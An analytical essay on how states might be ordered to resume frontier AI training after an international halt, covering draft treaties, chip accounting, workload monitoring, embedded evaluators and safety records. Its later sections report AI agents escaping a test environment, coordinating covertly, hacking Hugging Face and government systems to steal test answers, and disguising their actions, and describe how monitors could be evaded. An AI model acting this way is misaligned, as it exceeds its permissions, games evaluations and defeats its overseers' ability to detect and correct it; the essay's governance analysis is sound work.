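# Deciding the order in which states resume frontier AI training after an international halt

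## What a halt would stop, and what existing proposals say about restarting

Frontier training means training AI models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. It takes thousands of specialised chips and produces a model whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that no engineer set by hand. Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. An international halt would be an agreement under which states stop frontier training on their territory, whether by companies or governments.

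No international halt on frontier AI training exists, but researchers have drafted agreements that would create one, and most of these drafts treat the halt as temporary. When it ended, states might restart training together or one after another. If they restarted one after another, someone would have to decide the order of resumption, which is the sequence in which states may restart frontier training. An early place in that order could be very valuable.

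### Why anyone would want to be able to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has argued for a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, distinguishes an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium that lasts until the field has good grounds to think progress can resume without catastrophe, which the team thought might take decades. The team worries most about loss of control, in which AI systems far more capable than people pursue their own aims and nobody can correct them. But it argues that governments without that worry should still want the switch, because the ability to monitor and restrict training would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

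In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) insist on an international agreement because a country that stopped alone would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

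The same arithmetic applies when a halt ends. A state that waits half a year while its rival trains can lose a half-year lead or, if it was already half a year behind, fall nearly a year behind.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, and their November 2025 paper contains the full text of a model treaty. The treaty is meant to postpone artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its main limits are on training compute, measured in FLOP. No party may conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the code, data and expected size to a technical body, the expert staff that inspects, measures and certifies under the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing. Anyone may train below 10^22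 FLOP without asking permission. For post-training, meaning further training of a model after its first large run, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP and also applies to every model that predates the agreement.

These are low limits. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24, so both would have exceeded the ban's threshold several times over. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives an estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A halt on these terms would therefore stop much ordinary model-building as well as the largest runs. People could go on using existing models, and the technical body could authorise runs above the limits for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

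The drafters also limit hardware to make the FLOP limits enforceable. Nobody may keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach 10^22. The hardware limit therefore makes it much harder to evade the ban than to evade the monitoring of smaller runs.

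The drafters would also restrict some research, and they expect readers to dislike this part of the proposal. They want the restrictions because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. On the estimate they use, it falls by a factor of three each year, or about 240 over five years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of a five-year halt could then match one of 2.4×10^26 FLOP at its start, so the limit on computation would have prevented very little.

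When would the limits come off? Scher and colleagues offer suggestions and leave the details open. The conditions may include:

- a strong research field in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), with a record of solving such problems over several years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
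- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

Political leaders might add others, on unemployment or the concentration of power for instance.

Every item on that list describes the condition of the world, so none could be true of France and false of India. Under the last item, a single shared project might restart while every national programme stayed halted, and the question of order among states would then come up later or not at all. The draft's procedure for restarting applies to single training runs. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must stop it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The technical body can also propose new thresholds, which the executive council (the small political body that governs the agreement, at first just the United States and China) can veto. The thresholds are the same for every state,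 and the draft's exceptions, which depend on the type of activity, would not let one state train at a higher limit than another.

### How agreements end, according to Finke

The most careful treatment of the restart is in a workshop paper from July 2026. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, begins by observing that writers on AI treaties have naturally concentrated on the restrictions and given little thought to how to loosen them. He notes that some people see the lack of agreement on this as an obstacle to having a treaty at all.

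Finke looked for guidance in eight treaties or treaty families. Four deal with nuclear arms or defences against them: START and its successors, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. One covers biological weapons, and another, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, covers warships. The other two are the Paris Agreement on climate and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None of the eight has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved, so they offer no tested clause to copy for ending a halt. They have fixed terms and withdrawal clauses instead. START ran for 15 years with the option of a five-year extension, and either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. After the Washington treaty's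 minimum term, notice from one party ended the treaty for everyone within two years. Eight is a small sample, and Finke was asking how treaties end, not how they let their parties move at different speeds.

Finke therefore builds his own categories. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a cap on training computation, and he imagines raising it in steps. A relaxation condition must hold before the limits loosen for anyone; a termination condition is the special case that ends the agreement for good. He grades seven types of condition on four criteria: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when interested parties try to game it), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it holds), how much sovereignty it leaves the signatories, and how well it has worked in past treaties.

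| Type of condition in Finke's survey | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A shared global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A state withdraws, citing exceptional events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
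| A set date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Leaving the specification until later | n/a | n/a | High | Medium |

The objections behind the grades are more useful than the grades. If the halt has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse can spend the final period preparing to race. An incident-free record under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident. If restarting requires a global project that must include a certain state, that state gains leverage over everyone else's restart.

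Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, and only progress in preparedness scores high on it. By preparedness he means safety research together with society's ability to absorb the effects of AI. Progress in preparedness is also the one condition nobody knows how to measure. In an example he gives from work on blocking harmful outputs, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits once a system passed the first test would have relied on a result that wider testing soon overturned.

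Because of that difficulty, he recommends an agreement that runs for five years. In that time the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxation, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw on four months' notice, a period he bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date.

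Finke's proposal is a sensible way to buy time, but it postpones the hard part. An extension would also need agreement, so a state impatient to restart seems to have a reason to agree to nothing and let the five years run out. The cap would also slow progress more than halt it, since Finke accepts that better data and algorithms would go on improving models under it.

Finke doesn't directly address the order in which states would resume training. He proposes a single limit that rises for all signatories at once. He comes close to the question of order when he suggests that a condition might require every signatory to submit a plan for coping with advanced AI, but he doesn't ask whether states that submit one promptly could go ahead before those that don't.

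### Plan A

*AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, presents the restart as a story. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had already published the widely read scenario AI 2027, released it on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan's methods as a slower research timeline, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

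The two governments first declare where their chips are, and the world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that researchers everywhere can see how everyone else is doing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, set out four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026): buy time, make AI research totally transparent, spread AI widely (including letting other countries catch up), and keep the progress reversible. To keep it reversible, the parties would destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapsed, so that nobody could use them to race.

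The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the restart in *Introducing Plan A*. From the early 2030s, companies train under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise at the same time and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI systems roughly match the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work on alignment. The remaining countries join as what he calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He says including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

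Under Plan A, then, neither of the two states would resume training first. The plan sets no order for the other states, and Alexander's reason for thinking it doesn't need one is weaker than it looks, because those states could hardly count as bystanders. Rodriguez and Cox report that the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain, and that each would regulate its own companies.

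*Introducing Plan A* also contains the best argument against a slow restart. Arms control deals tend to break down. A small share of chips, which the AI Futures Project puts at 1.5%, would probably stay hidden, and a secret project could use them to build something decisive in a little over a decade. Ordinary hardware would also improve until dangerous training no longer needed a large data centre. Alexander uses these points against a fifty-year halt, but they also apply to a long queue, because the agreement has to hold for as long as the last state is waiting.

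Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%.

### The argument in 2026 is about pace

Most influential voices are asking for less than any of this. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints it in full and counts 1,224 signatories. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, and do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

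Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the statement's timing to a recent incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they want the option to pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

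Some signatories would go further. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed while opposing a stop, and promised to fight any system of "endless unachievable gates to proceed". This objection matters for the design of a restart, because people who suspect that a halt will never end, or will end for everyone except them, have good reason to oppose it from the start.

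Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed too, and then published two essays that roughly represent the position of the industry's cautious wing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. It proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that careful developers can build it safely,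 though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His company had sounded a little more open in June, when it argued, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*, that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The two positions are compatible, since one can want the ability to pause and hope never to use it. But they show how far off a halt is. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and a year later the head of a leading AI company rejected even a pause.

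### Whether, who qualifies, and who goes first

Suppose six states have kept a halt at 10^24 FLOP and decide to loosen it. States A and B may restart on 1 January, C and D on 1 July, and E and F on 1 January of the following year. Each pair is a cohort, a group of states that may restart on the same date. A state's place is its position in the order, so A and B share first place and C and D share second. The interval is the time between one restart and the next, here six months. A state's ceiling is the limit on compute or capability that still applies after it restarts. For A and B, the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP per training run.

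How much a state gains from an earlier place in the order depends on the ceilings. If everyone's ceiling stays at 10^25, C can train a model as large as A's on its first day back, and A's only advantages are six months of practice and whatever it learned about algorithms. If A's ceiling rises to 10^26 on the day C starts at 10^25, C remains behind for as long as the two ceilings rise together.

The states had to make three separate decisions to set that calendar. The first was whether anyone should train above 10^24 FLOP again. Relaxation conditions are meant to settle this question, and MIRI's list and nearly all of Finke's paper are about it. The second was which of the six states meet the agreement's requirements for individual states, such as admitting inspectors. Suppose A, B and C all do. The third was who goes first, and in this example C has to wait until July although it has met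 every requirement.

Letting each state start when it qualifies is a possible rule, but it is already a choice of order, so the second decision does not settle the third. The rule favors the states that can meet the requirements soonest, and the states that write the requirements will know which those are. Starting everyone together is also a choice. It works for two powers that watch each other closely, as in Plan A, but with six states, five would have to wait for the slowest, which could demand concessions in return for speeding up.

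## Ordering by verification readiness

If states restart as they qualify, their order depends on the requirements. One requirement, verification readiness (how well outsiders can check what a state's AI chips are doing), could determine the whole order. The states that outsiders can check best would restart first, and the rest would follow as they became easier to check.

The main argument for this order is that a restart makes a state harder to check. During a halt any large training run is a violation, so inspectors only have to find out whether one is under way. Once a state has restarted, large runs are legal up to its ceiling, and inspectors have to measure them. On the same chips, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP can look like a permitted run of 10^25 until the permitted run would have ended. The states still waiting will accept the wait more readily if they can measure what the states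 ahead of them are doing.

Ordering states by verification readiness also gives governments a reason to admit inspectors. During a halt, a state gains little by opening more sites than it has to. If states that opened more sites could resume training earlier, companies that wanted to train again would press their governments to let inspectors in.

### What inspectors would measure

Readiness has at least five parts, and inspectors could measure some of them today. One part depends on the difference between training a model and running a finished one (inference), as when a chatbot answers a question.

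| Part of readiness | What inspectors could record | Can they measure it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | The number declared, and an estimate of the number missing | Declared chips, yes; missing chips, only roughly |
| Inspector access | Which sites they can enter, at what notice, and what they may see there | Yes, by turning up |
| Telling training from inference | How many test runs their monitors identify correctly | On single chips and small servers, but not yet across a large data centre |
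| Protection for whistleblowers | Legal protection, rewards and safe channels | The laws, yes; whether people trust them is much harder |
| Time to detect a violation | Hours from the start of a staged violation to the alarm | At declared sites, yes; at hidden ones, no |

Inspector access is the part of verification readiness that states can most easily fake on paper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on AI research by the lead author of the MIRI draft, gives two precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. A body ranking states would do better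 to score the inspections that have taken place than the access rights states have granted, because both precedents would score equally well on rights alone.

Whistleblowing is one of the few tools that Scher considers ready to use. He would model rewards on those of the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A parliament could adopt these measures within a year, but an engineer in a police state might reasonably not trust them. Counting reports doesn't help much, because a lack of reports could mean that there are no violations or that workers are afraid to report them.

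### The chips nobody has declared

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Large training runs typically get around 40% of that, so each chip does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, then takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. The time a violator needs is therefore

days to finish ≈ 29,000 ÷ number of undeclared chips.

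The run takes 29 days with 1,000 undeclared chips and about five years with 16, the most the draft would allow outside monitored sites.

Now take four of the six states from the earlier example and give them different stocks of chips.

| State | Chips | Share declared | Undeclared chips | Time to train 10^24 FLOP in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 15,000 | about 2 days |
| B | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 29 days |
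| E | 20,000 | 95% | 1,000 | 29 days |
| F | 2,000 | 90% | 200 | about 5 months |

State F has declared the smallest share of its chips, yet it is the least dangerous of the four. State A looks more honest than E or F by percentage, but it could break the limit over a weekend. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that, for the world's chips as a whole, the risk depends on the absolute number that nobody monitors. To get down to 16 undeclared chips, A would have to account for 99.998% of its stock, and it would probably lose more than 16 to breakdowns and bad paperwork.

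The calculation assumes that someone has gathered the undeclared chips in one place and wired them together. Scattered chips would take much longer. But better algorithms shorten the time, since they let the same chips train a more capable model each year.

A technical body would also have to estimate how many chips are missing, and current estimates are poor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had located the buildings that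 house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large buildings.

Inspectors could search for the buildings instead. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (hardware with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips) draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which satellites can usually spot. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. By the formula, a site with 10,000 would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and one with 1,000 would need only a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that the satellite threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

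New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. During a long halt with good tracking, the stock of undeclared chips would age and become less important, though it would never fall to zero.

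This measure favors states with few chips, but the United States and China have the most chips and would probably have the most influence over the rules. Neither is likely to sign an agreement that lets a state with 2,000 chips resume training years before it does. Both could rank higher by moving chips into monitored sites or destroying old ones. The technical body could also set a threshold, such as no more than 1,000 undeclared chips, and stop ranking the states that meet it. B and E would then qualify together, and A would have a clear target.

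### Telling training from inference

People could keep using existing models during a halt, so most AI chips would stay busy. Inspectors would need to know what those chips were doing.

Nvidia's chips already report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings to tell training from other work without access to code, data or models. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of chip. On the hardest disguised workloads, of a kind it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also assumes that the chips' owner can't falsify the readings, and preventing that would require tamper-proof hardware.

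A sensor outside the chip avoids that last problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 recorded the current while the chip ran 17 different models. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that this method identified training with 97% accuracy, even on model families that were new to the classifier. Kimpson used the same kind of probe but recorded only the permitted work and set the monitor to flag anything that didn't resemble it, so he needed no examples of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

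Those figures are impressive for November 2026, but they come from one chip, and one false alarm is too few to establish a rate. If the rate held, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. The monitor also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the owner secretly trains while inspectors make the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would need to control the chips while they record.

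Other researchers are working on ways to monitor whole data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a building's power draw, in which training, unlike inference, produces a regular rhythm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a cluster. The owner must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Neither method would find a cluster that inspectors didn't know about.

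All this work suits a halt better than a restart. Once state A may train up to 10^25 FLOP, merely detecting training is no longer useful. Inspectors would instead need to know the size of the run, and the usual proposal is to rerun parts of the declared work afterwards and compare the results. That can expose a false declaration, but perhaps only after the state has its model. Scher lists chip-use verification among the tools that still need a lot of research. A body setting the order today could test whether a state would accept the sensors, but it wouldn't know how well they would work across a million chips.

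The last part of readiness, the time to detect a violation, depends on all the others. Inspectors could measure it by staging a forbidden run at a declared site, without telling the people who watch the monitors, and timing the alarm. The result is useful only when compared with the time a violator needs to finish a run. If A's 15,000 hidden chips can finish in two days, a whistleblower who takes a month to reach the technical body arrives too late to stop the run, but still in time for A to lose its place in the order.

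### Embedded evaluators as a test for companies

An inspector who counts a company's chips learns little about what it is trying to build. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

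Companies moved quickly to bring in outside assessors. By mid-October a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work inside Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

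The same idea could serve as a readiness test for states. A state would pass when every company doing frontier training on its territory had evaluators inside it whom other states trusted. Current practice is far from meeting the condition that other states trust the evaluators. Those at Anthropic and OpenAI work there at the companies' invitation, and Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American nonprofit's assessment of an American company. To pass, a government would have to make access compulsory and accept some evaluators chosen by its rivals.

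The first pilots also show that "embedded" can mean very different things. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors have no access to the company's internal messaging, and Apollo's staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement broke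 the original promise.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in AI companies may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. It would therefore be better to score access, resources and influence separately than to ask only whether evaluators are in place. A technical body could check whether evaluators may speak to anyone they like, whether they have the staff and computing power to run their own tests, and whether a bad finding has ever delayed a training run.

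### How CITES decided who could sell ivory

In the past, states have left a ban at different times, after outsiders had checked each country. In 1989 the parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, voted to ban international commercial trade in African elephant ivory. In June 1997 they moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to a less strict list and allowed each country one experimental sale to Japan, no earlier than March 1999.

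In the meantime, the three countries had to fix weaknesses that a panel of experts had found in their ivory controls and law enforcement. They also had to cooperate with other countries' police and put the proceeds into elephant conservation. International systems were also needed to track poaching and illegal trade, along with a procedure for stopping sales if either got worse. The CITES Secretariat verified that the countries had met the conditions. The Standing Committee, a smaller group of member states, then approved the sale in February 1999, and the three countries sold about 50 tonnes of ivory that April.

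The second round took much longer. In 2002 the parties conditionally approved sales by Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. They rejected Zambia and Zimbabwe, although Zimbabwe had sold ivory three years earlier. A compromise in 2007 enlarged the sale and let Zimbabwe back in. Only registered government stocks qualified, which excluded seized ivory and ivory of unknown origin. Buying countries also needed approval for their domestic controls. The Standing Committee accepted Japan's in 2006 but did not accept China's until July 2008. The four African countries sold about 102 tonnes late that year. When Tanzania and Zambia asked to sell ivory in 2010, the parties refused both.

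The rule about unknown origin would carry over well to chips. A state could train only on chips with a documented history, and any others that turned up would go into storage. However, the second sale had to wait for baseline figures on elephant numbers and poaching across many countries, so states with their own stocks in order waited years for something they didn't control. An order based on readiness would have the same problem if one of its tests depended on a worldwide chip register.

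CITES also shows the limits of checking. The experts could report that a country had secured its ivory, but the parties still voted on whether it could sell, and their votes reflected a wider dispute over whether any legal trade encourages poaching. Researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 sale did. Ivory is also much easier to control than AI training. An official can weigh and mark a tusk before it leaves the country, and a sale ends once the ivory ships, but a state that has restarted training must be monitored for as long as its ceiling lasts.

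### Objections to the rule

Money is probably the smaller part of the objection that ordering by readiness rewards rich countries. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first verification hardware for a deal between the United States and China would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A country that can afford frontier training can afford that, and a common fund could pay for the rest. States with small stocks would also have less to verify.

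Openness is harder for a state to add than inspectors or sensors. A country with independent courts and a free press already gives whistleblowers some protection before it takes any steps under the agreement. A one-party state may be unable to offer the same protection, even if it wants an early place. The technical body could let such a state compensate with more inspectors and sensors, and judge it mainly on how quickly they detect staged violations. That works for declared sites, but nothing fully replaces whistleblowers for finding hidden ones.

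The rule also makes the states that are hardest to verify wait longest, under the tightest limit. If B restarts with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, its 1,000 undeclared chips would need more than nine months to exceed it. A state still held at 10^24 FLOP could exceed its limit in 29 days with the same number of chips, and it has more reason to try because others are advancing while it waits. Letting that state go first would hardly help, since nobody could tell whether it kept to its higher ceiling. The danger is still a reason to avoid long intervals between restarts and to help the remaining states qualify.

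Governments will worry about secrets, because inspectors who can see enough to verify a training run may see enough to copy it. Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement risks leaking sensitive information. In one current pilot, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a halt, those other developers would include companies in the states still waiting to resume, and the governments of those states would be deciding whether to believe the report.

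Better tools would ease this. An engineer couldn't easily work out a model's design from the readings of a clamp on a power cable, and Scher suggests that AI systems could search a company's code and pass on only evidence of a violation. For now, most of the tools that protect secrets best still need research, while interviews and resident inspectors are ready to use but expose the most. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for surveillance or political repression. A state shouldn't earn an earlier place by spying on its own scientists, so the score would have to cover only what inspectors need to check the agreement.

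The most serious objection is that a state could quickly admit inspectors to gain an earlier place in the order, train for a year and then expel them. Access in the OpenAI pilots already has an end date. Apollo's team will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Those lengths are reasonable for a trial, but they would not guarantee that inspectors keep their access for as long as a state is training.

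An agreement could require a state to give inspectors access for a year or more before it restarts training, and could end its right to train on the day that access stops. CITES used both a waiting period and a procedure for stopping sales. Neither measure would take back the models the state had trained or what its engineers had learned. A low first ceiling on training compute would limit that loss, because a state that expelled its inspectors after a run of 10^25 FLOP would leave with much less than one that had reached 10^26.

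## Ordering by safety record

An inspector can confirm how many chips a company is using without knowing whether the company can control the models it trains on them. This is the case for ordering states by safety record instead, so that those least likely to cause a serious accident restart first.

A state's safety record can mean the incidents its developers have caused, or how well its authorities have overseen those developers by finding out about incidents, investigating them and making companies fix the causes. These two measures can rank states differently, because a state with a strict regulator may have more known incidents than one whose regulator never looks for them.

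### Counting the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

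That could count as one incident or as 700. The investigation also left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which a stricter count might include as separate incidents.

A month before, another OpenAI agent had got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the agent opened both public and non-public files, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the agency running the portal heard nothing until September. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, since the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. A simple count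 of incidents would not record how small the harm was or how long OpenAI took to report it.

The obvious rule is to count each incident against the developer's home state. Both incidents would then count against the United States, and Australia should not be marked down for being the victim. The rule is harder to apply when more than one state contributed to an incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body. If the weakness lay in the test's design, Britain might deserve some of the blame. The rule is also harder to apply when a company trains in one state and has its headquarters in another.

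A raw count of incidents is also biased against states with many developers, since a country with no frontier developers would have a perfect record. Dividing incidents by the amount of training or the number of agents in use could correct for this, but companies keep such figures confidential. For example, OpenAI removed some quantitative detail from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

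### The penalty for disclosure

Other states can count only the incidents they hear about. In the simplest case,

published incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share published.

Suppose state C's developers cause 20 incidents, notice 90% of them and publish everything they notice. State D's developers cause 60, notice a third and publish a tenth of those.

| State | Actual incidents | Noticed | Published |
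|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 2 |

If the states with the fewest published incidents restart first, D restarts well before C, even though D caused three times as many incidents. C could restart earlier by publishing less or by monitoring its models less closely, but neither would make anyone safer.

Voluntary disclosure can make a country's safety record look much worse, as OpenAI's figures show. In September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing behaviour its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted, along with six reports. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at 19 a month later, although most of the incidents dated from May or June. On a simple count, the American record would have become three times worse in a month because OpenAI was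 publishing old cases.

Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October had happened in June, and Forlini reports that the company did not know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the July break-in said that OpenAI noticed it only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. Agents may make detection harder by disguising what they do. METR found that an agent had successfully disguised its actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

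A company that discloses a lot may still not disclose everything. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German software wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public.

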